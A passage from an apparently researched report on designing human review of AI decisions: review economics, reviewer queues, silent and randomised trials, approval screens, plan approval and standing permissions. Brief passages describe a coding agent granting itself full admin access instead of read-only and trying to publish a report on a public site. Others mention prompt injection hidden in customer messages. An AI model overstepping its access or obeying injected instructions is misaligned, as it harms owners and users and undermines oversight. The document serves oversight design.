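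Tencent, the Chinese technology company, requires approval for certain types of operation in CodeBuddy, the coding agent its engineers use. The agent can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit files, run commands or contact other computers over a network. This is simple to enforce, but the same type of operation can have very different consequences. For example, correcting a typo and changing a password rule are both edits. Tencent therefore lets teams set looser rules for prototypes and stricter ones for projects with access to live systems or secrets.

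A team can also sort changes by their purpose. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso et al., 2026) describes a fictional team that lets agents install routine updates to third-party code on their own, because automated tests and a security scanner cover them. Ordinary features get a review at the end. Changes to the login module need an approved plan and then a review of each step. After a quarter of trouble-free updates and two login changes that raised serious questions, the team loosens the rule for updates and keeps the one for logins. Because the example is invented, it isn't evidence that the rules work, but it shows how a team can revise the rule for each type of change based on how those changes have gone.

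### When a review is worth its cost

Sorting by judgement leaves many classes in the middle, where a calculation can help. Suppose a company's AI system drafts payments to suppliers. Let *L* be the loss from one error and *c* the cost of one review, with *p* the error rate and *d* the detection rate as before. Without review, the average loss per draft is p × L. With review, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the company also pays *c*. The review therefore pays if

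p × (1 − d) × L + c < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong, each error costs €300, and each review costs €2, which is three minutes of work at €40 an hour. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × €300 = €3.60 per draft, more than the review costs. At a detection rate of 13.6%, a figure from research on reviewers' performance, the average saving is €0.82, so the company loses an average of €1.18 per review.

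The break-even detection rate here is c ÷ (p × L), or one third. A company that has never measured *d* cannot tell whether its own rate is higher. Even if *d* stays at 60%, the review costs more than it saves once the system improves enough to bring the error rate below about 1.1%, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that *d* will fall as errors become rarer.

Averages over a broad class of decisions can mislead. Imagine 1,000 drafts, of which 800 go to regular suppliers with an error rate of 0.5% and 200 go to new suppliers with a rate of 8%. The overall rate is still 2%. At a detection rate of 60%, reviewing every draft saves €3,600 and costs €2,000. But reviewing the drafts to regular suppliers saves only €720 and costs €1,600, while reviewing those to new suppliers saves €2,880 and costs €400. The company does better by reviewing only the drafts to new suppliers.

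The loss *L* has to include what other people lose. If a lender wrongly refuses a small loan, it might forgo €20 of profit while the applicant loses €300 by borrowing elsewhere at a worse rate. With the same error and detection rates, a review saves €0.24 if the lender counts only its own loss and €3.84 if it counts both. A review that costs €2 is therefore worthwhile only if the lender includes the applicant's loss.

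The formula leaves out some costs and benefits. Approval beforehand delays good decisions, and reviewers sometimes reject correct ones, so *c* should include the cost of both. Retrospective review avoids the delay but saves only the recoverable part of the loss. If that is half, the €3.60 saving falls to €1.80, which is less than the review costs. The company also learns from reviews how often its system is wrong, which may justify some of them even at a loss.

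### Rare catastrophic losses

The test works well for supplier payments because the company makes thousands of them and sees enough errors to estimate *p*. It works badly for an agent that could delete the company's main database, because deletions are too rare to estimate *p* from. Suppose a deletion would cost €5 million and a review would catch 60% of them. If the agent attempts a deletion once in ten million actions, review saves an average of €0.30 per action, less than the €2 it costs. If the rate is once in ten thousand, review saves €300 per action. The company can't tell which rate is closer to the truth from ten thousand actions without a deletion, since even a true rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce no deletions about one time in twenty.

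An average is also useful only if the company survives to make up the loss. A firm with €2 million in reserves can't cover a €5 million loss with the money it would save by skipping reviews over the following decade. The detection rate is doubtful too, because reviewers who have never seen such an error may not recognise one.

For these classes it is safer to decide by the size of the possible loss than by the average. Dayos does this by keeping its agent out of Tier 3. Another way is to cap *L*, as Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm, does for the agent that runs its payroll, according to another IMDA case study. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. Some action classes may always need approval, however clean their record.

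### Whether reviewers can keep up

A review that seems worthwhile still needs someone to do it. A reviewer who averages 3 minutes a case can handle 20 an hour, but assigning that person 20 an hour would cause long delays. Cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so the reviewer will sometimes have nothing to review and can't make up that time when cases build up later.

In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate μ, and review times vary randomly around their mean. The mean time from a case's arrival to its clearance is

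1 ÷ (μ − λ).

With μ at 20 an hour, this gives:

| Cases arriving per hour | Load | Mean time to clear a case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% or more | No limit; the backlog keeps growing |

Raising the load from 16 cases an hour to 19 adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the delay. If two reviewers share one queue at 95% load, the average delay falls to about 31 minutes. Real queues can be worse than the model. If an AI system finishes 20 drafts at once, the last one waits an hour, even if the queue was empty beforehand. Reviewers also need breaks, and few can concentrate on similar cases all day.

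Once the volume of cases exceeds review capacity, an organisation that can't quickly train more reviewers has three choices. It can slow the AI system, for example by pausing it whenever ten drafts are waiting. This protects review quality but gives up some of the system's speed. It can narrow the system's scope. If 25 cases arrive each hour and 9 belong to one troublesome class, removing that class reduces the load to 80% of capacity, though people must then handle those cases by hand or leave them undone. Or it can review less, by moving some classes to retrospective review or no review.

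If an organization reviews fewer decisions, it should keep the reviews that save the most money per minute of reviewer time. In the supplier example, a three-minute review saves €14.40 on a payment to a new supplier and €0.90 on a payment to a regular one.

Organisations that don't choose which decisions keep an approval step usually end up with hurried reviewers. A one-minute glance at a supplier payment costs about €0.67 and, even with a detection rate of 13.6%, saves €0.82, so it passes the cost test. But an hour of glances brings a net gain of about €9, compared with €32 for an hour of careful reviews with a 60% detection rate. A count of completed reviews would show only that the hurried reviewer clears three times as many cases.

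### What happened when software teams wrote more code

Software teams have met this problem early, because AI now writes much of their code and they keep good records of who reviewed it. Developers submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues normally check before the changes join the main codebase. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

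Output per active developer did roughly double, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total volume rose 3.1 times because more people were also submitting code, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of the total, and the company relied mostly on automated review to close the gap:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
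|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may read a change carefully and have no comments, so this does not measure the detection rate, but it is what one would expect from people short of time. Late in the period the company also began sending some changes through automated review and approval.

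Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps people would have caught little in the changes they no longer reviewed, or the automated reviewers caught the same errors. The damage may also not have surfaced yet, since He and colleagues had no data on outages, undetected defects or how hard the code would be to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had generous AI budgets. In a report on more than 10,000 developers by the analytics firm Faros AI, cited by Díaz and colleagues, AI use was associated with 98% more completed pull requests, 91% longer review times and 9% more defects per developer.

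He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The company they studied had a public target only for output.

Other software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI code. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

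Where people still check the work, the extra code can pile up before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Using every generation of tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%.

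Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate how unattended agents affect releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rise by 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software passes through stages, from lines of code to releases, and each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort. When a person must check AI's work, unreviewed output counts for nothing. They estimate that extra code can do very little to make up for scarce human effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). Suppose that at some stage 1% more incoming code initially raises output by 0.5%. With human effort fixed, doubling the code would raise output by 21%, and unlimited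 code would raise it by only 26%.

This does not prove that review alone held releases back, because design, testing and the decision to launch also take human effort, and the data do not cleanly separate them from review. The extra releases may also have had little value. New apps became more common in major app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

The model implies that a team short of reviewers gains little from a faster agent. Such a team gains more from an agent whose work takes less time to check, or from moving people to the later stages, as Demirer recommends in Eastwood's article.

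## Testing the AI system on real cases before it acts

An organisation needs to know the AI system's error rate, *p*, to work out whether a review is worth its cost. It can estimate *p* with a silent run, before any of the system's decisions take effect. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode.

### Setting up a silent run

The organisation first writes down which decision it is testing and what will count as a right answer. For the shop, the decision might be whether to pay a refund claim under £100, and the right answer is what its refund policy gives on all the evidence available a month later. If the system produces a score, the shop also sets the cut-off for paying before the test. Choosing it after seeing the results would make the system look better than it is.

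Clerks then decide the claims as usual without seeing the system's output. If they saw it, some would follow it, and their agreement with it would partly reflect automation bias. An NHS evaluation of software for chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, withheld the output from radiologists and other clinicians for this reason. A hospital also needs a rule for urgent findings, so that somebody outside the clinical team can tell the doctors if the system flags a likely tumour they missed.

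When the clerk and the system disagree, a third person judges the claim from the file, without knowing who made which decision. Suppose they disagree on 90 of 1,000 claims and the judge finds the system wrong on 40 of them. The clerk and the system can also make the same mistake, so the judge checks a random sample of the other 910 claims. If 2% of those are wrong, the system's error rate is about 5.8%, compared with 4% when only the disagreements are counted.

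The shop should break the results down by type of claim and by week, because a good average can hide poor results on foreign receipts or a decline after a software update. Small groups give rough estimates, and the number of clean cases that would justify ending approval must be calculated separately. A silent run tests only the cases that happen to arrive, so *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for stress tests with deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal.

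### Silent trials in hospitals

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial in Toronto of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. The team set the model's cut-off to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing one would do the most harm. From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while separate researchers recorded the model's predictions.

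The model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-back data from its development, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In the silent trial it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The development images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. After the team retrained the model, it scored 0.91 in a second silent trial, catching 97% of obstructed kidneys and correctly clearing 54% of the others.

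Kwong and colleagues also reported results by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postcode. The model detected more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group that had any, but some groups were tiny, and the 100% figure for girls came from six scans. The trial counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it, so it could not show whether some of those operations were unnecessary.

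Few hospitals have a standard procedure to follow. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) summarises an international review of silent trials, published in *Nature Health*, which found that researchers run these trials in very different ways and have no formal guidelines. Some trials used measures with little clinical value, and others gave no detail on how the model performed in the clinic. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18, several of which were not live evaluations. Direct evidence from live use was limited, mostly from rich countries and weighted towards radiology. A hospital therefore can't rely much on results from elsewhere, and *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and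 colleagues, 2025) identifies a major gap in local evidence of performance, equity and safety.

### Agreement by chance

Organisations often summarise a silent run by how often the system agreed with people. This can be very misleading when most decisions go the same way. Suppose the shop's 1,000 claims came out like this:

| | System pays | System refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks pay | 855 | 45 | 900 |
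| Clerks refuse | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The clerks and the system agree on 910 claims, or 91%. But if each paid 90% of claims at random, they would both pay 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance alone. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

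Here kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows that although the system agreed with the clerks on 91% of claims, it refused only 55 of the 100 that they refused. A system that paid every claim would agree with the clerks 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

Kappa treats both kinds of disagreement alike, although wrongly paying a claim and wrongly refusing one harm different people. The shop should publish the whole table alongside kappa.

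### Measuring disagreement between people

Whether a kappa of 0.5 is good depends on how well people agree with one another. If two clerks who judge the same claims separately have a kappa of 0.8, the system agrees with them much less than they agree with each other. If their kappa is only 0.5, the system does about as well as a colleague, and the shop may have a vague refund policy to fix before it automates anything. To measure this agreement, the shop has to give the same claims to several clerks, which it wouldn't do in normal work.

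Human raters can agree little with each other. In a labelling task in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of the internal workings of language models, the human raters' average agreement (kappa) with each other was 0.29 across 58 items, while the AI model's average agreement with them was 0.44. A model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other if it picks up what their judgments have in common without each person's errors. But when raters are this inconsistent, matching them is weak evidence that an answer is right.

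*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test for replacing human raters. The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining raters. The model passes if it does as well as at least half of the raters, with some allowance for its lower cost. The test requires the same people to rate every case, which rarely happens in an office where each case goes to whoever is free.

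*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The test needs at least three human ratings per case, from any raters. It repeatedly draws a sample of cases, replaces one human rating per case with the model's, and measures how the group's agreement changes. To pass, a model may by default increase disagreement by at most a tenth, so agreement could fall from 0.90 to 0.89, or from 0.40 to 0.34. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Even with the best prompting method for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and the result depended mainly on the task. About 100 cases were often enough, which makes the test practical for an organisation to run. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

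A model that passes can stand in for a typical rater, but the raters may all be wrong. If every clerk believes the shop never refunds sale items, but the policy allows it, a system that repeats the mistake will pass easily. The same limit applies to agreement with physicians in Utah's prescription-renewal programme.

### When nobody learns the outcome

The shop can usually settle a disputed refund by looking at the evidence again. A lender's refusals are harder to check, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

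In a silent run, the system's decisions are recorded while people continue to make the real ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered a limit of this method as a graduate student advising a microlending company. Repayment records show whether a loan officer was right to approve an application that the system would have refused, but there are no such records for applications that the officer refused and the system would have approved. A silent run can therefore show whether the system is right to be stricter than people, but not whether it is right to be more lenient.

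Suppose a lender's silent run has the same counts as the shop's. The officers approve 900 loans and 45 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5%. The system would have approved 855 of those loans, including 36 that default, and 45 that the officers refused. Its default rate would be 36 ÷ 900 = 4% if all 45 refused applicants had repaid, and 81 ÷ 900 = 9% if none had. Because the lender doesn't know how many of them would have repaid, it can't tell whether the system is better or worse than its officers.

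The most direct remedy is to approve some applications at random and see whether the borrowers keep up with their payments. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applications. About 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted normally. A lender that tested its system only on accepted customers would have greatly underestimated how many applicants would fall behind.

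But the refused applicants can't account for that whole gap. They made up about 31% of Monedo's other applications, and even if all of them had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only about 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way too, perhaps in when Monedo made the loans. Random approval is also expensive, and it leaves some people with debts they can't repay.

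In some fields, it is impossible to test an AI system on real cases before it acts. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered, and no hospital could continue treatment for randomly chosen patients to find out. A model that learns from such records may repeat the doctors' past mistakes, and its predictions of poor recovery can then become self-fulfilling.

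A cheaper remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues used existing credit scores to fill in likely outcomes for refused applicants repeatedly, then averaged the results. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in predicting the default rate among approved loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The method depends on reasonable starting scores, and in simulations it became less accurate when staff had overridden the scores using information the model lacked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the same difficulty. If a judge or loan officer saw something that nobody recorded, the data may give only a range for the system's performance unless the analyst makes stronger assumptions.

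Expert judgement can also substitute for a missing outcome when experts consistently agree on similar cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that this worked best in its simulations, apart from one known failure mode. The danger is that experts may agree because they share a prejudice.

The lender can also narrow the range with an experiment in which people still make every decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) proposes showing officers the system's recommendation on a randomly chosen share of cases. The lender can then compare officers' decisions with and without AI advice, provided that the advice affects repayment only through the decision. The lender can still only put upper and lower bounds on how well the system would perform on its own, but D'Amour explains that these bounds can be tighter,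 because each group of officers may approve applicants that the other would refuse. Whether applicants whom neither group would approve would have repaid remains unknown.

### What a randomised trial adds

A silent trial can't measure how people respond to the system's output, because they don't see it. Once they do, they may follow a wrong recommendation, ignore a right one or look less carefully at a case the system labels safe. *AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals should judge AI by its effect on patients. A silent trial helps to choose a model worth testing, but measuring that effect requires a trial in which the system influences care.

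The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is one of the largest tests of an AI system on real cases. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no decline in cancer detection.

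*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, which cover *interval cancers*, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

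| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are the best check on what the readers missed, but counting them took two years of follow-up. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard screening. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval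 from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that AI improves detection is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the women who have them.

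At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI supports dropping the second reader on lower-risk cases, but it did not test dropping both. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of marking suspicious areas, because the same women received both. However, the radiologists saw the system's scores and marks as they worked, so the results include the effects of any over-reliance on it.

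A shop can use the same design on a small scale. After the silent run, it shows clerks the system's draft on a randomly chosen half of the claims. Someone who doesn't know which claims came with drafts then judges a sample from both halves. If clerks make more mistakes with the drafts, the shop has found a problem that it could not have found in the silent run.

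## Designing the approval: for each action, for a plan, or in advance

After a silent run and a trial with clerks, the shop can connect the AI system to its payment software. The shop then has to decide what a clerk approves. A clerk can approve one refund, a plan that covers many refunds, or a rule that lets the system pay future claims. The earlier the clerk approves, the less time approval takes and the less the clerk knows about what will happen.

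### One refund, from request to payment

A customer claims £140 for a coffee machine that leaks. The AI system decides that the claim is valid and asks the shop's software to pay. Most toolkits for building agents let developers pause the agent here with one line of code. Holloran (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* that adding the pause is easy, and that the protection depends on what surrounds it.

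The trigger should be a rule in the shop's own software, such as "hold any refund over £100", not an instruction to the model. A cleverly worded message from a customer might cause the model to ignore an instruction, but it can't change a rule that runs after the model makes its request.

The request then goes to someone authorised to make the refund by hand. A clerk with a personal limit of £200 can approve this refund but not one for £5,000. Otherwise, staff could use the AI system to get around their own limits.

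If nobody answers within, say, four hours, the refund should not go out, in line with IMDA's advice to deny by default. But the shop shouldn't send the customer a refusal either, because nobody has decided the claim. It can pass the claim to another clerk and tell the customer about the delay.

A clerk's approval of a refund should cover only that refund. Software can enforce this with a *hash*, a short code computed from the refund's details. Changing any detail, even the amount by a penny, produces a different code. The shop stores the hash of the refund the clerk approved. Just before paying, the payment software computes the hash of the refund it is about to pay and stops if the two differ.

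Hours may pass between the approval and the payment. By then, another clerk may have refunded the customer by phone, or the approver may have moved to a job without refund powers. The software therefore checks the order and the approver's authority again before it pays. It also has to prevent one approval from causing two payments, which can happen if the clerk double-clicks or if a computer crashes after paying but before recording the payment. Holloran proposes giving each request its own identifier and refusing to act on the same one twice.

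The log records who approved what and when. The shop should also keep a copy of the screen the clerk saw and note whether the clerk opened the photograph. Without these records, nobody can tell months later whether the clerk overlooked a fault or never had a chance to see it.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The easiest thing to show the approver is the AI system's own explanation, such as "I'm refunding the customer because the machine arrived damaged". Holloran advises against relying on it, because the model that wrote the explanation also chose the action. If an attacker had hidden instructions in the customer's message, the explanation for the wrong action would still be convincing.

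The actual parameters are the amount, the order and the recipient that the system has sent to the payment software. Ordinary code can show these next to the shop's records. Holloran gives the example of a screen that reads "Refund $940.00 of $94.00". A reviewer would spot that mistake in a second, whereas a sentence about processing the customer's refund would hide it.

An action's parameters show what it will do, but they aren't enough to judge whether it should go ahead. A refund of £140 on a £140 order looks correct even if the photograph shows a different machine, so the clerk also needs the photograph. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system that reads students' enquiries, sets their priority and drafts replies, while staff see only a summary. Suppose a student asks for an extension and mentions in the last line that they have nowhere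 to sleep this week. If the summary reads "extension request, low priority", a careful member of staff will approve it and the student will wait, because the problem is visible only in the original message.

The reviewer may also need to know where the system was uncertain and what information it was missing. If the system could not open the customer's second photograph, the clerk should see that on the screen, because a confident summary would not reveal that it was based on only one photograph.

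### Making rejection as easy as approval

The University of Kent article points out that a process favours approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. Suppose approving a draft takes five seconds and rejecting it takes two minutes because of a form. A clerk who has doubts about 15 drafts in a shift can save nearly half an hour by approving them all.

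The form exists for a good reason, though. Holloran recommends giving the system a short reason for each rejection, such as "amount exceeds order total", so that it can correct the request or explain the problem to the customer instead of resubmitting it unchanged. A list of common reasons lets the clerk provide one with a single click. The clerk also needs a way to ask the customer a question or refer the claim to a colleague, since neither approval nor rejection is right for many doubtful claims.

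Besides the clicks, rejecting a draft means ten more minutes of work if the same clerk then has to handle the claim by hand. A manager who judges clerks by claims cleared per hour then penalises those who find errors. To avoid this, the shop can send rejected drafts to a separate queue or count a rejection as a completed case.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

A clear screen helps only a reviewer who knows what to look for, and the pilots in Olson and Sarter's flight experiment often did not. The researchers varied both the type of conflict and the design of the display. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier account of the experiment, describes the display comparison as one between graphics and text.

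Trust also mattered. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection, as did low trust in the automation. Presumably, pilots look less closely at instructions from a source they trust. The second finding is more surprising, since distrustful pilots ought to check more. Perhaps they use the automation less and so know less about how it behaves. This finding is a reason not to rely on training that only tells reviewers to be suspicious of AI.

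The pilots missed conflicts because the automation was hard to predict and gave poor feedback. The shop can improve its feedback by listing every change an action will make, so the clerk sees "refund £140, close account" instead of "process refund".

The shop can also have clerks decide before they see the system's draft. The screen shows the claim, the order and the photograph, and the clerk enters a decision. The draft then appears, and if it differs from the clerk's decision, the clerk looks at the case again. The clerk can compare the draft with a judgment made without its influence.

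But the clerk does the whole job, so automation saves little labour. If deciding a claim takes three minutes and reviewing a draft takes one, 100 claims take five hours instead of an hour and forty minutes. The extra time is hard to justify for small refunds but easy to justify for the two accounts a day that the shop might close for suspected fraud.

Clerks can also defeat the design by entering a careless first answer and switching to the system's draft when it appears, so the log should keep both answers. If a clerk switches in nearly every disagreement, including those where the system was wrong, the extra step takes time without protecting against errors. The pilots' difficulties suggest that deciding first will help, but not by how much. A shop can measure the effect by randomly assigning claims to the two screens and planting the same errors in both.

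### Approving a plan

A clerk or an engineer can also approve a whole task at once. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user to approve single actions or a plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans.

The difference in rejection rates shows that Claude Code's users do not approve everything. It also fits Anthropic's suggestion that many people answer permission requests by reflex. But it does not prove that people catch more errors in plans, because a rejection rate does not measure the share of errors caught. Suppose 20 of 1,000 permission requests are harmful and users reject 30. Those rejections could include all 20 harmful requests or none of them. If 500 of 1,000 plans are flawed and users reject 390, they could catch anywhere from none to 78% of the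 flawed plans.

Anthropic acknowledges that most single commands are routine, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Plans leave more room for personal preference, and a developer may reject one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to switch libraries or add a step. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful or have harder tasks. A fair comparison would require planting the same faults in both single commands and plans. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among single requests in a test with 1,053 people, but it reported no matching test for plans.

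Asking for approval of a plan still has advantages. An agent might copy a table of customers to a file, move the file to a shared folder and then make the folder public. A busy engineer could approve each step separately, but would probably object to a plan that listed all three. Approving a plan also interrupts the engineer less often. Forty requests at ten seconds each take almost seven minutes, and the engineer could use that time to read one plan properly.

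Approving a plan gives people less control over details that the agent settles later. Anthropic describes an internal case in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A plan to "set up billing access" would have looked fine. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, a step nobody would have put in a plan. An automated check stopped both actions.

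An organisation that approves plans therefore needs software that keeps the agent within them. The plan should name the files, systems and amounts involved, and the agent should have to ask again if it needs anything else. Irreversible steps in the plan can still require separate approval when the agent reaches them, because their exact parameters are known only then.

A mistake in a plan can also spread further than a mistake in a single action. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty kettle and the AI system proposes refunds for 300 customers. One approval replaces 300, which is sensible, but if the plan has the wrong purchase dates, all 300 refunds may be wrong. By the earlier cost test, the loss from one error is now 300 times as large, which justifies having a clerk spend an hour checking the plan. The shop can also refund the first ten customers and check those payments before continuing.

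### Standing permissions and how they widen

With a standing permission, the shop agrees to refunds before anyone has claimed them. No clerk will look at the individual payment first, so the limits have to do the clerk's work. Suppose the shop normally pays out about £9,000 a day in small refunds:

| Limit | The shop's rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Damaged goods only, with money returning to the original card | The system sends a refund to a stranger's account |
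| Cap on each payment | £100 | One very large mistake |
| Total cap | £12,000 a day | Thousands of small mistakes in one night |
| Expiry | 31 March | The permission outlives the refund policy behind it |
| Withdrawal | Any shift manager can end it at once | Staff watch a fault continue while they look for someone who can stop it |

Both caps are necessary because a fault or fraud can keep each refund below £100 and still empty the account. Withdrawing the permission works properly only if the software checks it before every payment. If the software checks only once, at the start of a batch, refunds already in the queue will go out after the manager has said stop. The permission gives only the shop's approval, so it can't replace any consent the law requires from the customer.

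Permissions tend to widen with use. Claude Code's users can write *allow-rules*, which let the agent run matching commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It also reports that 5% allowed every such command and another 43% had rules with nearly the same effect, such as permission to run anything with Python, a programming language. A developer may write that rule to run one test script, but it also lets the agent run Python programs that delete files or send them to a stranger.

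Anthropic does not state whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of users with a rule, about 24% of active users wrote a very broad one. Either figure is high, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

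These figures describe settings and don't measure harm, and Anthropic published them to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check. They still show a weakness in the usual design. The option to stop asking appears in the middle of a task, when the user wants to get on with it. Nothing later prompts the user to withdraw the permission, so a permission granted out of impatience stays in place.

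Anthropic's automated mode suspends the broadest rules and keeps the narrower ones, but the broad rules return when the user switches to another mode. Other remedies are simple to build. The software can offer the narrowest rule that covers the request, end that rule when the session ends, and show people their unused permissions once a month. An organisation can also let only administrators grant the broadest rules, so that a tired employee can't.

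### Signed mandates for an absent buyer

A standing permission is harder to use when the business relying on it did not give it. If an AI agent tries to buy shoes with somebody's card, the merchant can't tell whether the cardholder wants them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, addresses this with *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what a buyer has authorised.

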